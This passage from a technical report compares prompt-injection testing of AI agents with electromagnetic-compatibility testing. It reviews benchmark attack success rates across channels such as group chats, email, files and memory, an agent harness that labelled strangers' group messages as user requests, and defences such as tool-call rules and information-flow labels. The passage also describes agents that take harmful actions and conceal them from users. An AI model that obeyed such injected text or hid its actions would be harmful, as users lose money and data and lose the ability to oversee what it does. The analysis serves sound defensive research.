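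| Test | Attacker | Channels | Agents | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan arena | 464 people who could revise their attacks | One passage in a tool result, file or screen | 13 models | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, a final answer that hides it | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| LivePI | A fixed set of attacks | Group chats, email, local files, code repositories, public web notes | OpenClaw with 5 models | The attacker's goal, achieved because of the planted content | 10.7% to 29.6% of cases |
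| StakeBench | 13 fixed templates, each adapted to 12 product categories | Reviews, ratings, product details | 2 browser agents with 2 models each | The attacker's goal, achieved through an action | 41.67% to 68.59% of runs |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks written by a program | Material in professional tasks | 22 models | The attacker's goal, checked by a program | 2.4% to 91.4% |

The StakeBench row covers only indirect attacks. The benchmark also has nine templates that alter the user's own request, as a reference.

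### Why the rates differ

GPT-5 was tested in both the arena and StakeBench, so the choice of model can't explain the gap between its results. It carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of arena attempts, while both StakeBench agents that ran on it achieved the attacker's goal in at least 41.67% of runs.

Part of the explanation is how each test selects its attacks. An arena attempt could be a beginner's first guess, whereas for StakeBench, Wang and colleagues ran candidate templates on two other models and discarded a large fraction as unrealistic, repetitive or hard to score. The attackers' goals also differ. Steering a shopping agent towards a particular product is close to what the agent is already doing. Wang and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on how well the attacker's goal matched the user's, much as Mavali and colleagues found with harmless distractors.

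The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In the arena, contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 8,648 out of 271,588, or 3.2%. Counting only the 67,634 attacks that contestants submitted gives 12.8%. Neither rate shows whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but contestants still succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

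The arena's rates are lowered further by a concealment rule, which in 34 of the 41 scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also met the concealment criteria, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 23.7%, so its rate without the rule would be about 2% instead of 0.5%. The rule makes sense when the user could still prevent the harm, such as a missed deadline, but the higher figure is the relevant one for a payment that can't be reversed, because telling the user afterward doesn't undo it.

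StakeBench accounts for concealment by recording separately whether the attacker achieved their goal and whether the user's task went wrong. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs, and the agent usually still completed the shopping task. A tester who checked only the purchase would have given many of these runs an EMC grade of A, which means normal operation throughout. Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded most often, and their victims, such as a competitor whose product the agent passes over, take no part in the conversation.

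Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to guess both. But the rates average over contestants whose skill varied widely, so an expert could beat the published rate even with less information. Most models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them more vulnerable. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2, 35% worked on the version without reasoning and 30% on the version with it.

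### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text every time, while an adaptive attacker changes the text based on how the agent responds. Fixed attacks are easier to repeat and compare, but they go out of date as developers train newer models to resist them. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

The arena's replay experiment shows that an old collection of attacks can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition and two others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost immune, while attacks that beat the strongest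 model are a demanding test for all the others.

Replaying the same attacks can still show progress between model versions. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks did not always work again even on the model where they had first succeeded, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a particular attack text works.

Adaptive attackers also share and reuse attacks that work. In the arena, 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that adaptive attacks get past defences that had looked strong against fixed ones, based partly on another human competition. In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard likewise stopped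 nearly all standard attacks but not all adaptive ones.

Hiring hundreds of people for every test is impractical, so some benchmarks use a model as the attacker. *AgentRedBench* (2026) covers 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Jira, plus 50 scenarios that chain several services together. In each run:

1. An attacking model writes new text for the scenario and the service.
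2. The test software places it in a simulated copy of that service.
3. The agent works on a harmless request from the user and reads the text along the way.
4. A judging model scores the attack as a success, a partial success or a failure, and also scores the user's task.

The scenarios leave the limits of the agent's authority unclear, as real requests often do. This makes them harder to score, because the judge has to decide what the user would have permitted. Each run uses fresh text, so a model can't do well just because its training included the test. But this also means two models never face exactly the same attack, so comparing them requires enough runs for those differences to average out.

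*AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a program that searches for attacks on the files where agents keep their standing instructions, memories and skills. Cases from its results were saved as a fixed test set. For each of five kinds of file, some cases try to get text into the file and others test what happens when the agent later uses it. Codex failed 65% of the time on both kinds of case.

That result is worse than Gadgil and colleagues' early attempts to overwrite such files suggested. The two results are compatible if an automated search finds attacks that a few manual trials miss. A channel inventory should therefore record how hard testers tried, as well as whether they succeeded.

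### One agent on different channels

LivePI's total rates hide much larger differences between channels. This table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded:

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
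| Local files | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

When OpenClaw ran on Claude Opus 4.6, 18 attacks succeeded. These included all 15 attacks in group chats but only one of the 150 in local files, email and web notes.

Zhao and colleagues traced the cause to OpenClaw's code. When someone posts in a group chat, the harness stores the message under the role "user", which normally marks a person's request to the agent. Results from tools get a different role. The model therefore receives a stranger's message labelled as a request. The attack worked even from an account that had never been linked to the agent and could not message it privately.

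A better model did not help because the error was in the path to the model. OpenClaw labels a group message by how it arrives, and a list of who could write to each channel would have called that label into question before any attack. Correcting the label should help, but it may not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that models also judge who is speaking by how the text sounds.

The local files, email and web notes are easier to compare because all three used the same ten ways of presenting an attack and the same five goals. GPT-5.3-Codex failed in 17 of 50 cases when the text was in a local file and in none when it was in a web note. One plausible reason is that the file was a handoff list, which is meant to tell the reader what to do next, while the agent read the web note only as reference material. The user's request also differed between the channels, so these are not true paired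 runs, and the difference in failures can't be attributed to the location of the text alone.

The totals depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. If every row counted equally, Claude Opus 4.6's rate would be 30.4% instead of 10.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's would be 50.8% instead of 27.2%. The right weights for a user depend on how often their agent reads each channel, so someone who never adds the agent to a group chat can ignore the first row.

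Some rows are also imprecise. Four successes in four repository cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat their cases to measure random variation, so the ranking of the three models with rates between 27% and 30% could easily change in a second test.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

Zhao and colleagues then added two protections to OpenClaw. The first searches incoming text for patterns typical of injected instructions before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call before it runs, using fixed rules based on the tool, its inputs, any warnings from the first protection and whether the session has already handled suspicious material. It allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The researchers wrote seven of these rules for their own set-up, for instance to protect the wallet's recovery information.

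With GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. Across 123 harmless tasks with 899 tool calls, it sent eight calls to a person and blocked one.

Both results look better than a real user should expect. The researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules, and no attacker then tried to get around those rules. The zero also depends on people rejecting the calls sent to them for review, which Choi and colleagues' button attack shows is not guaranteed. The interruption rate was low partly because the seven rules did not cover many of the tools used in the harmless tasks.

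The second layer is still more promising, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. A rule that holds every transfer from the wallet works whether the request came from a group chat, an email or a channel nobody has listed.

### Results for the newest models

The models in the arena and LivePI have since been replaced. PromptArmor's leaderboard gives these rates for some of their successors, with a setting of five runs per case and medium reasoning effort:

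| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Given the margins of error, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be equally robust, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 could not. PromptArmor promotes the benchmark for its high attack success rates, so it has a reason to prefer attacks that work. That preference should affect the overall success rates more than the ranking of the models.

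Newer models are usually more robust than the ones they replace, but not always. Grok 4.7's rate was 33.3%, far below Grok 4.5's, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3, which had a rate of 31.4%. A developer who upgraded from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro without repeating the tests would have made the agent easier to attack.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. Attacks on another model in the same family succeeded 2.87% of the time, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That is about 14 times GPT-6 Astra's rate, so a result for one GPT-6 model may not hold for the whole family.

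OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models to resist injections. A model may therefore learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than injections in general. PromptArmor's results are consistent with this, since they show a smaller improvement than OpenAI's between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, from 33.3% to 7.6% (about fourfold). The two tests also use different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

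Anthropic's figures vary with the environment and the number of attempts:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 adaptive attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
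| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 adaptive attempts per scenario | 2.09% |

The browser and Gray Swan figures come from The Decoder, and the coding figures from Digital Applied (2026); both summarise Anthropic's system cards. The result of zero applies to browser agents in Anthropic's own software, which has protections that another company's product may lack. Some attacks on the same model succeeded in the more general Gray Swan test.

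Earlier results show that repeated attempts can greatly increase an attack's chance of success. According to Superalign, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

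If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each one would have made a success nearly certain well before the 200th. The lower figure suggests that nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios, while in others the attacker succeeded quickly. The number of attempts before a failure is the closest equivalent in these tests to an EMC susceptibility threshold. But it depends on the attacker's skill as well as the agent, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same attacker.

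Few developers have published enough detail for such comparisons. VentureBeat compared disclosures in early 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for 1 to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI's system card had no equivalent. If a developer doesn't say whether safeguards were on, its attack success rate could describe either the model alone or the complete product. Anthropic shows the difference for its Chrome extension by testing each model without safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones.

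### Attacks on deployed products

These tests all assume that an attacker has already decided to target the agent, so they don't measure how often people plant such text in real inboxes or on real websites. Attacks may be very rare in practice even if they often succeed in tests. But a low success rate can still lead to real losses because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

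Researchers have found serious weaknesses in products that people already use. Cross reports that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, let an indirect injection extract data without the user doing anything. The flaw is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-32711, but that record is not evidence that anyone stole data through it. Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack on the Gemini CLI also extracted private data, although it began with the user supplying the image.

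In both cases, the consequence depended on what the product let the model do after reading the text. Tests of the model alone would have missed these faults and OpenClaw's labelling error.

Testing is moving towards complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan arena between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a newer three-week contest that pays people to find indirect injections in production agents, including their harnesses. EMC laboratories also test complete products. Reflection is helping to pay for the contest and has its own reason to want the results, because its Beam 1.0 model failed 72.9% of the time on PromptArmor's leaderboard.

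## Where the comparison with electromagnetic compatibility fails

Four practices from electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) testing carry over to agents with little change:

| EMC practice | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| List every port where energy can enter | List every channel, with everyone who can write to it |
| Run a separate test for each path | Alter one channel at a time in paired runs |
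| Put the equipment in its most susceptible mode | Give the agent a vague request, a long task and its widest permissions |
| Record the level at which a fault begins | Record the exact text, its position and how often the agent failed |

The last row is the weakest match. Designers can use a threshold in decibels to work out how much more protection the equipment needs. They learn much less from finding that a text misled an agent in 12% of runs, because nobody can say what a text half as strong would be.

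### Disturbances that arrive with the signal

Most equipment can keep disturbances out because the disturbances differ physically from the inputs it needs. A mains lead carries power at 50 or 60 Hz, so a filter can pass the power and block a radio signal at 10 MHz. If the circuits inside a case don't need radio waves, a metal shield can keep out nearly all of them.

The travel assistant has no such option, because the workshop dates and an attacker's request can arrive in the same email, and the assistant needs that email to do its job. The TAB results showed that cleaning the text too thoroughly can stop an agent from finishing its task.

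EMC engineers have a similar problem with radio receivers, whose antenna ports have to let outside energy in. MIL-STD-461H has three tests for these ports:

- CS103 covers intermodulation, in which two unwanted signals combine inside the receiver to create a third on the frequency it is tuned to. Transmitters at 310 and 320 MHz can disturb a receiver tuned to 300 MHz, because 2 × 310 − 320 = 300.
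- CS104 checks whether the receiver responds to signals outside its intended band.
- CS105 covers cross-modulation, in which a strong signal near the receiver's frequency changes its amplification. The variations in the unwanted signal then appear on the wanted one.

The Department of Defense leaves the buyer to decide, for every kind of installation, whether these tests apply and at what level. It gives no fixed procedure for any of them, and for CS103 and CS104 it tells testers to choose the equipment and method case by case. Receivers vary so much that testers have to understand a particular design before they can write a meaningful test, so the manufacturer proposes a procedure and the buyer approves it.

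The test levels are also a compromise. A field of 200 volts per metre, the limit for equipment on the outside of an aircraft, could deliver about 8 watts to a receiver at 300 MHz, while ordinary communication receivers can detect a tenth of a trillionth of a watt. The Department of Defense warns that levels based on the real surroundings will often place unreasonable demands on the design, and offers levels that current designs can meet as an alternative. A buyer who sets an agent's failure limit by what current models achieve makes the same compromise. An agent that passes is about as good as its rivals, but it may still be unsafe where the buyer plans to use it.

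When the receiver responds in a CS103 test, the tester turns off each signal in turn. If the response remains, the combination of signals did not cause it. Testers who alter two channels of an agent also need runs with each channel altered alone, to tell whether the combination caused a change in behavior.

However, the disturbances in all three tests enter through the same port as the wanted signal but lie outside its frequency band, so a better filter may still help. An injected instruction is more like a disturbance on the exact frequency to which the receiver is tuned, where the Department of Defense often requires no immunity. In RS103, the test with radio waves from an antenna, Army and Air Force receivers with a connected antenna have no requirement at their tuned frequency. A receiver with a permanently attached antenna may perform worse within its own band during the test, as long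 as it works properly afterwards. The Department of Defense calls this kind of interference a "front door" event because the energy enters by the route built for the signal.

Nearly everything that disturbs an agent arrives through inputs it is designed to read, so the same exemption would leave almost nothing to test. The requirement to recover is more useful. Testers could remove the altered text, start a new task and check whether the agent behaves as it did before the alteration. The agent in *MemHarmBench* that kept naming the wrong company after the imported note was gone would fail this test.

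### Text has no amplitude

A threshold of susceptibility makes sense only under two conditions. Testers must be able to put disturbances in order of strength, and equipment that withstands one level must also withstand every weaker level. If P(x) is the probability of failure at level x, the second condition is

P(x₁) ≤ P(x₂) whenever x₁ < x₂

When it holds, a tester who finds no faults at the limit can skip everything below it.

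Radio signals meet the first condition, because halving the field strength weakens the signal without otherwise changing it. But cutting words from an instruction can reverse its meaning instead of weakening it. For example, "Do not book the hotel" becomes an order to book it if the first two words are removed.

Ranking texts by length, repetition or forcefulness doesn't reliably predict their effect. In Leong's tests, for example, most models deleted files more often after a colleague's casual request than after a forged claim of authority. A tester who tried only the more forceful text would have underestimated the danger.

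CS101 adds a safety margin by roughly doubling the ripple normally allowed. Without a scale, agent designers also cannot add such a margin, because nobody knows how to write an email twice as misleading as the worst one an agent is likely to receive.

For agents, the closest equivalent to a level in electromagnetic testing is the number of attempts before a failure. But that number reflects the attacker's persistence as well as the agent's resistance, and a single better-written message could make it out of date.

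EMC engineers cannot always rely on the second condition either. The Department of Defense requires equipment to work at every level up to the limit because, in documented cases, equipment withstood the limit but failed in weaker fields at the same frequency. Its example is equipment with automatic gain control, which reduces amplification when the incoming signal is strong. A strong disturbance probably made the circuit reduce its amplification, while a weaker one got through at full amplification.

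### A weak signal with the right pattern

Davy Pissoort, an EMC researcher at KU Leuven, and Keith Armstrong, a consultant, report a much larger effect. Pissoort and Armstrong, in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks*, describe two cases in which equipment passed tests in radio fields of 100 volts per metre. The strength of the field rose and fell smoothly 1,000 times a second, which is the usual pattern in civil tests. When the rate of this modulation matched the operating frequency of a circuit in the equipment, a field of only 10 millivolts per metre was enough to cause trouble. The difference is

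20 × log₁₀(100 / 0.01) = 80 dB

so the equipment was at least 10,000 times more susceptible to the second pattern.

A second required test revealed the problem by accident. It switched the field abruptly on and off 1,000 times a second, which added weaker components at multiples of that rate, such as 3,000 and 5,000 times a second. One of these was very close to the sensitive frequency. If the circuit had run at a slightly different frequency, the second test could have missed the problem too.

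Pissoort and Armstrong do not identify the equipment or publish the measurements, so these two cases show that such a weakness can occur but not how common it is. The explanation is still plausible. Both pieces of equipment had sensors powered by alternating current, and a disturbance at a sensor's own frequency resembles the signal the rest of the circuit is built to accept. Similarly, the distractors in TAB did more harm when they resembled the agent's task.

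A tester can find the dangerous pattern more easily for a circuit than for an AI agent, because an engineer can look up the circuit's operating frequencies and add a few tests. Even so, when MIL-STD-461A, an early version of the Department of Defense's standard, told testers to use the worst modulation for each piece of equipment, they usually did not know which one that was. The current version instead specifies a single pattern for the CS114 and RS103 tests.

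For equipment that responds slowly, such as flight controls, it also suggests adding a test in which the whole signal stops for half of every second. The pauses make some equipment more likely to fail, but they make other equipment less likely to fail by giving it time to recover. No single signal pattern is therefore the worst for every product.

For an agent, the equivalent of an operating frequency is its current task, which changes with every request. Testers can write distractors that match 20 chosen tasks, but users will soon request tasks outside that set.

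### Sources that adapt

Attackers change their methods in response to defences, whereas a refrigerator motor does not start producing a new kind of interference when the radio next to it passes a test. Adaptive attacks have got past defences that stopped fixed ones.

EMC has an adversarial branch that studies intentional electromagnetic interference, which is energy generated to disrupt, confuse or damage electronics for criminal or terrorist purposes. The tools range from cheap satellite navigation jammers to microwave sources that fit in a vehicle. Jamming has repeatedly affected civil aviation, and many other incidents are hard to trace.

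Engineers in this branch can start from the attacker's equipment. In open space, the field at the target is

E = √(30 × P) / r

where E is the field in volts per metre, r is the distance in metres, and P is the effective radiated power in watts, which includes the focusing effect of the antenna. A device with an effective power of 1 watt produces about 5.5 volts per metre at a distance of 1 metre. An attacker who wanted 200 volts per metre at 10 metres would need about 130 kilowatts, and four times as much at twice the distance. A fence or a thicker wall therefore makes the attack more expensive. The International Electrotechnical Commission's test method for these attacks, IEC 61000-4-36, includes guidance on working out test levels from the characteristics of the source.

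Distance weakens electromagnetic interference, but it doesn't protect an agent, because an email has the same effect wherever it is sent from. Only rules about who may write to a channel can keep an attacker out.

Physical limits also protect electronics less well against an attacker who knows the target. By the same formula, producing a field of 100 volts per metre at a distance of 10 metres requires about 33 kilowatts, but producing 10 millivolts per metre requires only a third of a milliwatt. In principle, someone who knew the right modulation for the equipment that Pissoort and Armstrong describe could disturb it with far less power than a mobile phone uses. Walls and imperfect aim would raise both power requirements, but the stronger field would still need 100 million times as much power as the weaker one.

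In such a case, the attacker relies on knowledge of the target instead of brute force, like an attacker who tailors an email to a particular agent. The comparison with EMC therefore works better for accidental disturbances and crude attacks than for attacks based on studying the target.

### Lists that stay open and systems that change

EMC engineers have a complete list of the ways energy can reach a circuit, but not of the disturbances that will arrive. In *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, Armstrong and Pissoort (2019) expected several changes within a few years, including 5G networks whose frequencies and power levels were still unknown, power converters that switch faster and create more noise at high frequencies, and wireless vehicle chargers of up to 22 kilowatts, which could leak as much as half of their magnetic field into their surroundings. They also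 complained that common immunity tests ignored phones within 50 mm of equipment, even though people routinely put them there.

A product that passed its tests in 2019 could therefore encounter a new disturbance, but that disturbance would still have to enter through one of the four coupling mechanisms. An agent can receive new content through a new route, for instance when a user connects it to another service.

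Equipment can also change after its tests. Solder joints crack, connectors corrode and repairers fit counterfeit parts. Even normal operating conditions can differ from those in the laboratory. Pissoort and Armstrong cite a motor drive tested at 25 °C with a light load. At 40 °C, with a full load and a supply voltage 10% above normal, it gave off ten times as much interference, which suggests that its filter was much less effective under those conditions.

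Language models change because developers replace them, not because they corrode, and a newer version can be easier to attack, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. The rule to test the version the manufacturer will deliver is harder to follow when another company hosts the model. An EMC laboratory can keep a tested unit for later comparison, but the user of a hosted model may lose access to the tested version or not learn that it has changed.

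### Why immunity testing alone cannot show safety

Pissoort and Armstrong argue that, contrary to common belief, equipment whose failure could kill someone may still be unsafe after passing immunity tests at levels well above the usual ones. They start from the required level of safety. In their account, the UK's Health and Safety Executive expects a company to weigh the cost of improving a design if the risk of death exceeds one in a million per person per year. Engineers generally allow electromagnetic disturbances to contribute a tenth of the total risk, or one in ten million. Pissoort and Armstrong conclude that engineers need 99.99999% confidence in the design, or 99.99% for the most dangerous occupations.

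Members of the committees that write common civil immunity tests say the tests cover 80% to 95% of everyday disturbances. The tests leave out lightning and other rare events that may well occur during a product's life.

A 5% gap in coverage is not a 5% risk of death, because a disturbance outside the tests does not always cause a fault, and a fault does not always kill someone. Still, tests based on everyday conditions only weakly support a claim about one death in ten million.

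The second part of the argument is about the number of states a digital system can be in. Pissoort and Armstrong imagine a simple safety device with four inputs that can each take 256 values, plus 16 on-off switches. They count 2⁴¹ possible combinations, which would take 2.3 days to run through at 100 billionths of a second each. Testing with a radio field would mean repeating this at 230 frequencies to cover a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 MHz, for each combination of four angles and two antenna orientations. This would take about 12 years of continuous testing.

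The example contains an arithmetic error. Each input with 256 values needs 8 bits, so there are 4 × 8 + 16 = 48 bits and 2⁴⁸ combinations, 128 times the example's count. Armstrong and Pissoort used the correct number in 2019. Each frequency would then take 326 days to test, and the tenfold range would take about 207 years for one angle and one antenna orientation. All eight arrangements would take more than 1,600 years.

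They consider this exhaustive test necessary because digital systems are non-linear, so success in one state does not guarantee success in a similar one. That is true, but a tester can put an upper bound on the average failure rate without trying every state, by randomly sampling the conditions the system will meet. For example, 300 sampled runs of an agent without a failure can rule out an average failure rate above about 1%.

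But sampling takes many runs to rule out rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in ten million takes about 30 million. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Testers can't sample conditions that arise later, and an attacker will look for conditions that they missed.

The third part concerns combinations of problems. Standard immunity tests generally apply one disturbance at a time to equipment in good condition. Pissoort and Armstrong cite Michel Mardiguian's work showing that a radio field can seriously reduce a device's immunity to short electrical bursts. They suggest, as a modest estimate, that a laboratory would have to repeat its entire test programme 150 times: 50 for worn or faulty parts, 50 for disturbances that differ from the standard ones, and 50 for combinations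 of the two.

Some standard test signals are also simpler than the real disturbances, partly to keep the test equipment affordable. The usual burst test, for example, applies pulses of a fixed size at a fixed rate. In a real switch, the pulses become larger and less frequent as the contacts move apart. Fixed injection templates for agents are simplified in much the same way.

Pissoort and Armstrong conclude that designers should build systems that detect and handle errors during operation. The techniques they recommend come from the safety standard IEC 61508, and the IEEE 1848 project was adapting them to electromagnetic disturbances.

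### Counting the runs for an agent

A test programme for the travel assistant grows in the same way. Its inventory has 12 channels. Suppose testers try five kinds of content in each one: a command, a forged fact, a request for an extra job, irrelevant text that resembles the task, and an outdated value. They add each kind at the start, middle and end of a task, with 300 runs every time:

12 × 5 × 3 × 300 = 54,000 runs

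This slightly overstates the work, because some combinations are impossible. Tool descriptions, for example, always arrive at the start.

The testers also need to alter some channels together, such as the organiser's email and the venue's web page. There are 66 possible pairs of channels and 25 combinations of content for each pair. With all changes at a single position, that makes

66 × 25 × 300 = 495,000 runs

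The table shows how long this would take if each run lasted one minute and the testers ran 100 copies of the assistant at once:

| Channels altered together | Arrangements | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at three positions | 180 | 54,000 | 9 hours |
| Two, at one position | 1,650 | 495,000 | 3.4 days |
| Three, at one position | 27,500 | 8,250,000 | 57 days |

Agent tests are easier to speed up than EMC tests. Testers can start another copy of the assistant in seconds, but to double its speed, an EMC laboratory needs another shielded room and another unit to test. A well-funded company could therefore test every pair of channels before a release.

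Testers can also alter many channels in each run, choosing combinations so that they alter every pair of channels together at least once. This needs far fewer runs, but one alteration may hide another. If a forged date makes the assistant give up early, testers learn nothing from that run about how it handles the false address on the venue's page.

The totals are still too low because each kind of content is counted as one text. A command can take many forms, and Rashidi's results suggest that wording alone can make a large difference. If the testers divide 300 runs among 30 wordings, each wording gets ten runs. One that works 5% of the time would then have a 60% chance of failing in all ten.

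EMC testers can't measure every frequency, but they know how far apart their measurements can be. For tests between 1 and 30 MHz, the Department of Defense assumes that resonances are at least about 2% of the test frequency wide, and it spaces the measurements so that at least one should fall inside each resonance. Engineers can use smaller steps for equipment with unusually narrow resonances. Nobody has a comparable rule for choosing which wordings to test on an agent. Two sentences that differ by one word may have the same effect or opposite effects, so testing one doesn't guarantee how the agent will respond to the other.

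### Which failures belong to testing itself

Untested combinations, unforeseen disturbances, simplified test signals and later changes to the product also cause problems in EMC testing. They are limits of testing in general, so they do not count against the comparison. Agent developers can learn from EMC that raising the test level, or adding more tests of the same kind, does not solve them.

The comparison fails for four reasons. Text has no scale of strength, testers do not know how far a result for one wording extends to another, the list of routes into an agent is open-ended, and an attack does not get harder with distance. EMC engineers rely on physics in these cases, and EMC offers no substitute for it.

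EMC engineers treat disturbances on the wanted frequency and deliberate attacks as special cases with their own rules, but for agents both are normal conditions. The most relevant EMC practices may therefore be those for special cases, such as writing a procedure for each product, checking that the product recovers, and starting from what an attacker can reach.

An EMC laboratory can report that a display withstood 109 dBµA on a particular cable. A tester of the travel assistant could report that a named version booked no hotels in 300 runs on a given date, with a particular set of banners on the venue's page. That result is useful for comparing versions and finding faults, but shortening it to "immune to web pages" would be misleading.

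## Design measures for the channels that testing cannot cover

When testing alone cannot show that equipment is safe, electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) engineers rely on its design. They either shield the equipment so heavily that almost no disturbance gets in, or build it to detect its own errors and stop before those errors cause harm. Agent designers have developed comparable measures, but each one also prevents the agent from doing some legitimate tasks.

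### Heavy shielding and safe states

The armed forces have long put safety-critical electronics in rugged enclosures with enough shielding, filtering and surge protection to survive years of wear. Armstrong, in *Managing Risks Due to EMI Needs More Than Immunity Testing*, calls this the "Big Grey Box" method and explains that it is too large, heavy or expensive for many cars, aircraft and medical implants.

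The alternative comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with harm from control systems that go wrong. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, appeared in 2000 after about 20 years of work by industry and universities, according to Pissoort and Armstrong. Engineers who follow it design systems that detect errors during operation and either correct them or switch to a safe state. For example, if someone opens the guard on a cutting machine, the safety system stops the blade before a hand can reach it.

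These techniques were not a response to electromagnetic interference. But interference can do harm only by corrupting signals, data or power, so many of them work against it:

- **Redundancy.** Three sensors measure the same thing, and the system uses a value that at least two agree on.
- **Error-detecting codes.** Extra digits in a message reveal whether something has changed it.
- **Self-tests.** The system feeds itself a known input during operation and checks the output.
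- **Watchdogs.** A separate monitor checks that the program goes through its steps in the right order.

One disturbance can cause the same error in two identical channels at once. Armstrong suggests inverting the signal in one of them, so that the disturbance makes them disagree.

IEEE 1848-2020, published in April 2021 (IEEE, 2021), adapts such techniques to electromagnetic disturbances and covers equipment from specification to disposal. IEEE says a version for machinery has been in development since 2023. One measure in IEC's voluntary guide *Medical electrical equipment* (2024) is counting how often a device has to retry an operation, which can reveal persistent interference. It is unclear how widely engineers use the IEEE standard. In 2025, In Compliance Magazine's *EMC Risk Management* was still asking to hear from people who had used it.

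If error detection moves a system to its safe state too often, the system is unavailable when people need it, and Armstrong warns that owners then tend to disable the safety system. Armstrong therefore recommends modest shielding and ordinary immunity tests for everyday disturbances, with error detection for the rare ones that get through.

An agent usually has a safe state, such as leaving a payment or an email as a draft and asking the user to approve it. But users who get too many of these requests may start to approve them without reading.

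### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps untrusted text away from consequential decisions, which makes it the closest match to heavy shielding. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES that labels each piece of data by how far to trust it and who may read it. Data that combines several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. FIDES works as follows:

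1. A tool returns a result, and FIDES labels it by origin. A company database might count as trusted and the public web as untrusted.
2. If the result would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable. The model that plans the task receives only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a separate model, which has no tools, to read the text and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
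4. Before a tool call runs, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool and blocks any call that breaks them. *SPA* (2026) explains that this check covers both the planner's whole context and the inputs to the call.

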